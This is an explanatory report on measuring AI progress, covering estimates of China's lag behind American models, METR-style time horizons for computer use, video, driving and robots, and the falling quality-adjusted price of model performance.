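All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A forward-looking lag estimates how long China will take to reach the present American level, and it can be much longer. scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 161 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026, and projected that the Chinese trend line would reach that score in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot AI's own trend line reaches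 the same score in late December 2026. Both forecasts depend on the trends continuing.

A month also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in months is a larger gap in ability. thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models, and at least four. This was a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but thezvi added that "the months are denser now".

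### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's estimated lag can depend on the choice of tests. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To rule out a faulty installation, it checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then compared V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks.

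| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software: PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
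| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cybersecurity: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Overall capability, in points | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The benchmark scores look closer because each test mixes easy tasks, which both models solve, with hard ones that neither can.

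V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics and beats Opus 4.6 on all three contests. But all three models score above 90% on them, which leaves little room to show a difference. Harder problems may reveal one. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath three months later, as scaling01 notes.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. V4 Pro also matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science in CAISI's results, so DeepSeek's claim isn't false. The extra six months come mainly from tests that DeepSeek didn't report: PortBench (translating programs into another programming language), ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity challenges. V4 Pro is 14 to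 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on each of these.

V4 Pro may do worse on these tests because DeepSeek put less effort into those skills, or because its scores on familiar benchmarks overstate what it can do elsewhere. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that the second could happen without cheating, because many developers buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Their scores then rise, but the improvement may not carry over to tests that nobody prepared for. American developers do this too, so the tests any developer chooses to report are less reliable.

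### Can a US agency's private tests be trusted?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI, as part of the US government, probably has a political agenda. It also contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap seems to widen, with one from Artificial Analysis in which it stays roughly constant. Outsiders can't rerun a test whose questions CAISI keeps private, so they can't check it for mistakes or bias.

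CAISI replies that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it couldn't have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the suite could still have been unfair from the start. Because its five domains count equally, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, two of V4 Pro's weakest areas, make up 40% of the total. Someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably choose other weights and get a shorter lag.

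But secret questions can explain only part of the result. CAISI lists two of the nine benchmarks as held out, and one of those, the ARC-AGI-2 set, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. The largest gap, 39 points, is on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI describes elsewhere as public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on that test from a subset of the tasks, which is a separate weakness.

The chart from Artificial Analysis is also consistent with an eight-month lag, because a constant gap can be eight months long. CAISI describes the American lead as roughly eight months over the period and doesn't claim that it is growing.

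### GLM-5.2: one model, two lags

Two months after V4 Pro, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. CAISI fitted the two scales separately, so strong results in other fields could not raise the cybersecurity estimate.

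The British government's AISI reached a similar result with its own tests, which also makes American bias a less likely explanation. It found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks but like the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, depending on the length of the task.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. But on PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2, below the 60% it gave the older Opus 4.6 in its DeepSeek report.

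The narrowing of the gap from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that China was catching up. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics contests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

The four-month lag corresponded to a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Both American models date from April 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. A backward-looking lag leaves out such jumps because it shows only when American models were at GLM-5.2's level, not how much they have improved since.

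Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. The British and American governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*, K3 averaged 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control of the target system in 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its average understates the most it can do. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the results measure capability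 rather than what the public can use.

### The gap from July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the gap seemed to close and then open again. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it was ninth because newer American models had passed it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On the version of the index used in August, though, K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each scored 60 points, only three fewer than Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In early October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

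On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index, with harder tests and 60% of the weight on questions or answers that are not public. Although no model changed that day, the gap between the leader and the best Chinese model grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46.

Much of the increase comes from two new tests, each with a weight of 15%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 59% and K3.1 Pro scored 34%, which adds 3.75 points to the index gap. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on it. Artificial Analysis counts K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, and no open-weight model scored above 28%, so this test adds at least another 2.7 points. Together, the two tests account for more than half of the 12-point gap.

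Either version can misstate the gap. Public tests can make it look too small if developers have trained for them or if every model scores near the maximum. A new suite can make it look too large if it happens to stress skills that Chinese developers haven't worked on. The results varied widely by test. K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with 67%, but it scored 37% on the general exam HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

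By late November, the gap had grown from 12 points to 18. This time most of the change came from a new model. Fable 5.2 scored seven points higher than Opus 5.5 had in October, while K3.1 Pro's score rose by one. The 18-point gap was 28% of the leader's score, whereas China Daily's figure seven weeks earlier was 3%. The switch to harder tests could explain much of that difference, so comparing the two percentages directly could greatly exaggerate how far China fell behind.

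Converting the 18 points into months requires knowing when an American model first reached the equivalent of 47 on version 5. Scores from version 4 can't be used for this, so older models need scores on the new tests. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this projection assumes Chinese developers will find it harder to learn from American models' outputs. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months from Epoch AI as if it were a gap in general intelligence. That figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity and compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models.

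As of early December 2026, the best-supported estimate of China's general lag is still around six to eight months. This estimate is based on CAISI's results from April and July and on K3's position relative to the ECI trend lines. No comparable measurement yet covers both K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether November's larger gap in points also means a longer lag. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published on 4 December, Qian also describes Chinese models as consistently months behind on general benchmarks.

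### Other countries

Much less is known about the rest of the world, because few models from other countries have enough scores to place them. In Epoch AI's data, Medium 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in May 2025, scores 134.9, close to the 134.1 of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six and a half months older. But the interval around Medium 3's score runs from 124.9 to 136.5, which is too wide to give a useful estimate of the lag. More recently, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 21 points below K3.1 Pro.

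It can be hard to say which country a model belongs to. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In November 2025, DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in these data, 154.0, which under that listing put Britain level with the United States at the frontier. If each model counted only for the country where its developer's parent company is based, Britain would have no model near the frontier. A smaller country's lag may therefore depend more on the rule for assigning models to countries than on any test result.

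### Why models, patents and money don't measure capability

Some rankings of countries count resources and activity instead of testing models. The Next Web, citing the AI Index, reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30. Private investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. China had 69.7% of the world's AI patents and 23.2% of its AI publications.

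These counts don't measure capability, since which country is ahead depends on the count used. The United States leads in investment by a factor of 23, but China is far ahead in patents. There is no known way to convert either count into test scores or months. Having more notable models doesn't put a country ahead, because the frontier depends only on the best model. A country with one record-setting model would be ahead of a country with thirty slightly weaker ones.

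The counts themselves are also uncertain. The AI Index warns that its investment figure probably understates China's spending because it leaves out money the state channels through its own funds. For patents and papers, the result depends on what gets counted. Business Today, reporting on the same edition, puts China's share at 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024 and 17.8% of that year's AI papers.

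Inputs still matter for predicting where a country will be in a few years, so people cite China's researchers, data and electricity as signs that it will catch up. Qian argues that these advantages are smaller than they look. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Developers in both countries train their models largely on the same mostly Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and the big Chinese platforms are closed to outside crawlers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and developers also need advanced chips and memory to turn power into better models, which China lacks.

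## Comparing text, images, video, computer use and physical tasks

The estimates of China's lag come mostly from tests of text, code and mathematics. Progress with images, video, computer use and robots is harder to put on the same scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the best AI scores as of early 2026 as 66.3% on OSWorld, where a model operates a desktop computer; 66.0% on Video-MMMU, where it answers questions about educational videos; and 66.7% on VBench-2.0, which grades videos that a model has generated. Nearly equal scores on these tests don't mean that AI is equally good at all three tasks.

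Stanford HAI gets closer to a common measure by dividing a model's score by a human score on the same test. People score 72.4% on OSWorld and 74.4% on Video-MMMU, and AI reaches 92% and 89% of those scores, respectively. But the ratio depends on which people took the test. The human score on OSWorld comes from computer science students, while the one on MMMU, an exam with diagrams and charts, comes from the best human expert. The ratio also doesn't account for how long the tasks take, and matching people at two-minute jobs is a smaller achievement than matching them at jobs that take a day.

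METR's time horizon accounts for the size of tasks. It is the length of task, measured in minutes of human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This unit could in principle describe a proof, a spreadsheet or a drive across town. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied it beyond the software tasks for which METR had designed it.

### Estimating horizons from published scores

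METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public results for many models, then estimated how long their tasks take people. These estimates vary a lot in quality. METR had timed people on all but about 24 of the 170 tasks in its own software suite. For the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it averaged times from two experts, and for OSWorld it used the length of recorded demonstrations. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, timed himself on problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, he estimated about 8 minutes for an easy puzzle, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on how long similar puzzles had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

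Some tasks are short, but most people fail them. METR accounted for this on three of the benchmarks by counting the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the longest takes about 24 minutes. If only 10% of people solve that question and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it counts as a four-hour task, longer than the whole exam.

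METR then used its usual curve with an allowance for guessing:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, and t, h and β are again the human time, the model's horizon and the slope. When results were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated h and β together. But most leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. In those cases METR set β to 0.6, about the average slope on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the published score.

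Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 1-minute, 4-minute and 16-minute tasks, and guessing doesn't help. Assuming a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-minute horizon should complete 92%, 77% and 50% of them respectively, or 73% overall. A published score of 73% therefore implies a 16-minute horizon. By the same method, a score of 90% implies a horizon of about 77 minutes, far longer than any task in the test. If the true slope were 1.2, that 90% would imply only 29 minutes.

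METR found that this shortcut usually came within 25% of the original estimates on its own suite and was never off by a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, and greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

### A shortfall in level and a shortfall in rate

In early 2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics and code, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

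Computer use had a shorter time horizon than coding. A 50-fold gap is log₂ 50, or 5.6 doublings, which is a lag of about 23 months if horizons double every four months. A 40-fold gap gives 21 months and a 100-fold gap gives 27. The doubling time affects the lag more. For a 50-fold gap, the lag is less than a year if horizons double every two months and almost three years if they double every six. The lag won't change if both horizons keep doubling at the same speed.

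Driving improved more slowly than coding. If a driving system and a coding model start with the same horizon, and the coding model's horizon doubles every four months while the driving system's doubles 0.6 times a year, then after two years the coding model's horizon will have grown by a factor of 64 and the driving system's by a factor of 2.3. By the trend-line formula used for countries, the driving system's lag grows by 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8 months, every month. Comparing horizons at a single point in time isn't enough to tell whether a shorter horizon reflects a fixed delay or a growing one.

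The computer-use estimate is among the least certain in the study. OSWorld had only overall scores, so its horizons depend on the assumed slope. The gap may also have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which the OSWorld paper found in more than 75% of sampled failures. Better tools might fix these without any improvement in planning. METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain similarly short horizons on WebArena, a test of using websites, where models could read a page's underlying structure.

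### When longer tasks aren't harder

METR used the slope, β, to check its assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length divides a model's odds of success by less than 1.28.

At a slope of 0.25, a model that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete 32% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 14% at a slope of 0.6. A shallow slope also makes the horizon more sensitive to small changes in success rate. If a model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%, its horizon grows by about 75% at a slope of 0.25 but by about 26% at 0.6.

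Video understanding failed this check. On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

Even the length of the relevant footage hardly affected the success rate, at least for GPT-4o mini, a small model. METR tested this because long videos may just contain more irrelevant footage. It ran the model on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +0.3.

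METR's explanation is that a question about a long video needs no more steps than one about a short video, whereas debugging a large program can take more steps because each fix can reveal a new problem. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, since they can skip through the video. A horizon based on people's actual answer times might still work, but METR did not have those timings.

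Long documents raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. This doesn't imply a horizon of days. METR doesn't count searching a huge text as one long task, because many people could split the work between them. By the same rule, transcribing ten hours of speech isn't a ten-hour task.

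Time horizons can also stop working as a measure on a benchmark as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the time humans needed to answer a question predicted its difficulty fairly well for weaker models. The best models did nearly as well on questions that took humans a long time as on quick ones, so METR couldn't measure their time horizons reliably. It suggests reporting the percentage of correct answers in such cases.

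### Computer use, images and video in 2026

Stanford HAI collected these scores in early 2026, so they leave out the models released since.

| Task | Test | Best AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a desktop computer | OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Using websites | WebArena | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| Answering college-level questions with images | MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| Reading analog clocks | ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.1% |
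| Learning from educational videos | Video-MMMU | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Generating faithful videos | VBench-2.0 | 66.7% | none given |

Computer use improved fastest of these. The best OSWorld score rose from about 12% to 66.3%. If every task took the same time and METR's slope of 0.6 held, this rise would equal about four and a half doublings of the time horizon. But people finish the typical OSWorld task in about two minutes, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could do an afternoon's work on a computer.

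How well models understand an image depends heavily on what it shows. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched the best human expert on MMMU, while the best model on ClockBench, GPT-5.4, read about half of the clocks correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9% on MMMU and 8.9% on ClockBench. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people.

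Clock reading is improving, though. The best model scored just 13.3% in the first ClockBench results in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on 5,000 synthetic clock images. The models got better at familiar clock styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands, so a developer could raise its score on one set of clocks without giving the model a general ability to tell the time.

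The figure for video understanding is probably too low, because the Video-MMMU leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of 2026. The top entry is a small model with 8 billion parameters, and the second is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current systems may be able to score much higher. A second measure from the same test shows a larger gap between models and people. Human experts' scores rose by 33.1 percentage points after they watched a video, while the best model on this measure, GPT-4o, gained 15.6. About a third of the models did worse after processing the video.

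Generated images and videos rarely have a single correct answer, so evaluators rely on ratings. VBench-2.0 combines automatic checks of qualities such as physics, human bodies and common sense, and Google's Veo 3 has the top score. Video-Bench uses GPT-4o as a judge, and nearly every model it covers scores lowest on motion among the measures of picture quality. Neither test records how long the work would take a person, so neither can produce a time horizon. For still images, Stanford HAI illustrates progress with pictures that eight versions of the image generator Midjourney made from one prompt between 2022 and 2025. It also presents Arena's vision ranking as a measure of image generation, but that ranking includes models such as Kimi K2.5, which describe images in words and don't generate them, so it is better evidence about image understanding.

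Stanford HAI's chapter on technical performance has sections on language, images and video, reasoning, agents and robots, but none on recognizing or producing speech. Readers therefore can't use it to tell whether speech is ahead of video or behind it.

### Driving

METR's result for driving covers only Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), using data from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from third-party apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements (when the driver takes over or the system switches off) and converted it into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between failures. That chance is 50% when t equals m × ln 2, so an average of one hour between failures gives a 50% horizon of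 about 42 minutes.

METR acknowledges that drivers may use Tesla's system only where they expect it to work, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, although METR isn't sure how to interpret the claim. At city speed, even 1,000 miles would give a time horizon of 23 hours. Tesla's growth of 0.6 doublings a year is therefore weak evidence about the best self-driving systems, which may have had much longer horizons all along and improved at a different rate.

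More recent figures measure how widely people use these services. Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Baidu's Apollo Go completed about 11 million driverless rides in China that year, 175% more than the year before. Trip counts also depend on permits, fleet size and demand, so their growth doesn't show how much the driving improved. Crash rates come closer to measuring ability. Waymo reported 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections through September 2025, compared with 198 expected of human drivers over the same miles in the same areas. Those figures are the company's own, and they cover cities with mostly good weather, where staff can help the cars remotely.

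### Robots

In its highlights, Stanford HAI contrasts robots' 89.4% success rate in simulation with 12% on "real household tasks". The contrast is misleading because both figures come from simulators. The 89.4% is from RLBench, in which a robot performs 18 short actions such as stacking objects. The 12% is from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 simulated household tasks that can involve several rooms and many objects. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, the winning team's account, reports that the tasks average 6.6 minutes. The two results therefore show that long household tasks are much harder than short, controlled ones, but not how often robots succeed in people's homes.

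The 12% figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team in the 2026 challenge completed 41.2% of attempts on the official private test. The 2025 winner had completed 12.4%. The contest also gives partial credit, called a Q-score, for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The 2026 runner-up scored 0.615, compared with 0.260 for the 2025 winner.

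The rules changed between the two years, so the rise needs some adjustment. The organizers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to 1.5 times. The new tasks are also shorter. People average 397 seconds on the original 50 tasks and 352 seconds on all 100, which implies an average of about 306 seconds on the 50 new ones.

The 2025 winners also entered in 2026, which allows a comparison on the same tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that their robot-control model's Q-score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, despite the tighter time limit. The model scored 0.392 over all 100 tasks, which implies about 0.413 on the new ones. The new tasks seem slightly easier, but not by enough to explain the runner-up's score of 0.615.

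METR's method gives a rough estimate of the best known horizon in both years: about 40 seconds in 2025 and about four minutes in 2026, assuming that every task took the average time and the slope was 0.6. But the human times come from people steering the simulated robot by remote control, which is presumably slower than using their own hands. Switching on a radio, one of the tasks, takes a person in the room a few seconds. A four-minute horizon in robotics therefore represents less human work than a four-minute horizon in coding.

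Length may not be the main obstacle either. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge*, another account by the 2025 winners, reports that their system had nearly solved some tasks but failed all ten attempts at others. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks in the 2026 public set but completed only 45.4% of its attempts, so the remaining problem for most of these tasks is reliability.

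General-purpose models have also begun to control robots directly. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated robot using tools for observing and moving. Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's own model. The comparison favors Astra because the team picked tasks on which Astra had already done better in trials.

In a broader test described by He and colleagues, Astra attempted all 100 tasks once, with help from material prepared from human demonstrations, and completed 37%. With only 100 attempts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Preparation and execution together averaged more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, while a person steering the robot needs about six minutes.

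### Evaluators test what is cheap to score

Physical tasks are harder to test than mathematics problems, which can be scored with just a list of answers. The private test for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 20 versions of each of the 100 tasks, or 2,000 attempts. If every attempt ran to the time limit, the test would take about 293 hours in total. A simulator can run many attempts at once, and the runner-up's system handled up to 100. One real robot would need about 12 days of continuous running, and someone would have to reset the house after each attempt.

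The cost of testing also affects which skills improve. METR argues that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times and reward every attempt that passes the tests. Practice is more expensive for robots because each attempt needs a real machine or a detailed simulation. Progress may therefore be fastest in the fields that are measured best, and a trend drawn from them would overstate progress elsewhere. METR adds that people may create benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect models to improve soon.

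Automatic scoring can overstate progress even in software. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks. Its cross-domain study also leaves out most paid work. The nine benchmarks test few of the skills required in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Why the main indices miss most of this

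Of the 14 benchmarks Zhu considered from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, only MMMU-Pro included images. Zhu left it out of the main analysis because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 model configurations to at most 66. In a plain average of all 14, a gain of 40 percentage points on MMMU-Pro would have raised the average by less than three points. The current Artificial Analysis index has no category for images, video or speech, and neither does CAISI's scale. The data behind the ECI do include some vision tests. A large improvement in speech or robotics could leave all these measures unchanged.

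To include robots, an index like the ECI would need new tests and also systems that can be scored on both those tests and the existing ones. EquAct, the specialized robot controller that holds the RLBench record, and Waymo's driving software don't take science exams. Models such as GPT-6 Astra could link the tests because they can do both robot tasks and science exams. But Astra scored 37% on household tasks with prepared material that text benchmarks don't supply, so including this score in the fit would count some of that help as the model's own ability.

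## Adjusting progress for price

GPT-6 Astra used an average of 70 million tokens on each household task, and tokens cost money. Researchers can therefore measure progress by how good the best system is at any price, or by how much a fixed level of performance costs, which is called its quality-adjusted price. The first measure matters to a mathematician stuck on an open problem, while the second matters to a company that sorts a million routine emails a month, because a model that was good enough for that work last year is still good enough.

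### Following the cheapest model

To measure a quality-adjusted price, an analyst can fix a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

ln p(t) = a − bt

Here p(t) is the lowest price at date t, measured in years. The price falls by a factor of e^b each year.

Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, and these were the cheapest models to reach that score:

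| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The first and last prices alone imply a 27-fold fall each year. The line fitted to all six prices gives a 40-fold fall because it starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. GPT-4's score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a weak model could reach it partly by luck.

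Across all the benchmarks and score levels, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on older tests fell slowest, and Epoch AI could track it for about a year and a half. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That trend is based on four models, and the yearly rate assumes the price would have kept falling at the same speed for another five months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

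### Estimates since then

Later studies count the tokens that a model uses as well as the price of each token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the two to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of fixing one score, they fitted a single equation to models with different scores:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂t

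The second term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a cost-conscious buyer would not choose it.

Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it came from only 13 data points and its interval includes a rise in cost.

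Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that prices have fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price after a year is 7.9% of the original (0.53⁴), roughly a 13-fold fall. The estimate covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science, chess and puzzle games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3-mini, which the article calls o3, reached that score in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004. That 725-fold fall is more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical. The score is adjusted for guessing, and 75% corresponds to 81.25% correct answers, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.

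The price of a given performance level falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. An average rate of decline therefore depends on how many recent levels it includes. A company that plans to keep using an older performance level can expect smaller savings than the headline rate suggests.

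Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023, which accounts for about a sixth of a 13-fold fall on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by looking separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Their cost fell about 4.6-fold a year. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

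Few buyers will save as much as these estimates suggest. The threshold method assumes that people switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, and Pplware reports that Epoch AI acknowledges they don't. Developers may also train small models for the benchmarks, so that a cheap model matches an older one on the tests but not on practical tasks. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr writes that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. But subsidies exaggerate the rate of decline only if they cover a growing share of costs. If companies had always charged half of what a model cost to run, prices would have fallen at the same rate as costs.

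### How a quality-adjusted price index works

The threshold method follows the cheapest model at a few chosen scores, but a statistical agency that wants to adjust national accounts for AI prices needs an index that covers the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds one for text and code models from 21,024 posted prices, most of them recovered from archived web pages. Zhu also estimated models' capabilities from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to the ECI's, and could match prices to capabilities for 500 models.

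The simplest index compares each model's price with its price a month earlier. From January 2025 to July 2026, this matched-model index fell by only about 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Buyers gain mostly when a better model arrives at about the same price as an old one, and the index can't measure that gain.

A hedonic index can, because it estimates how much buyers normally pay for extra quality. Zhu's version fits this equation to all the prices in a 13-month window, then moves the window forward a month at a time:

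ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

The coefficient β is how much log price typically increases with each additional standard deviation of capability. The month effect δ_t shows how prices changed for models of the same capability, and the index is built from these monthly changes.

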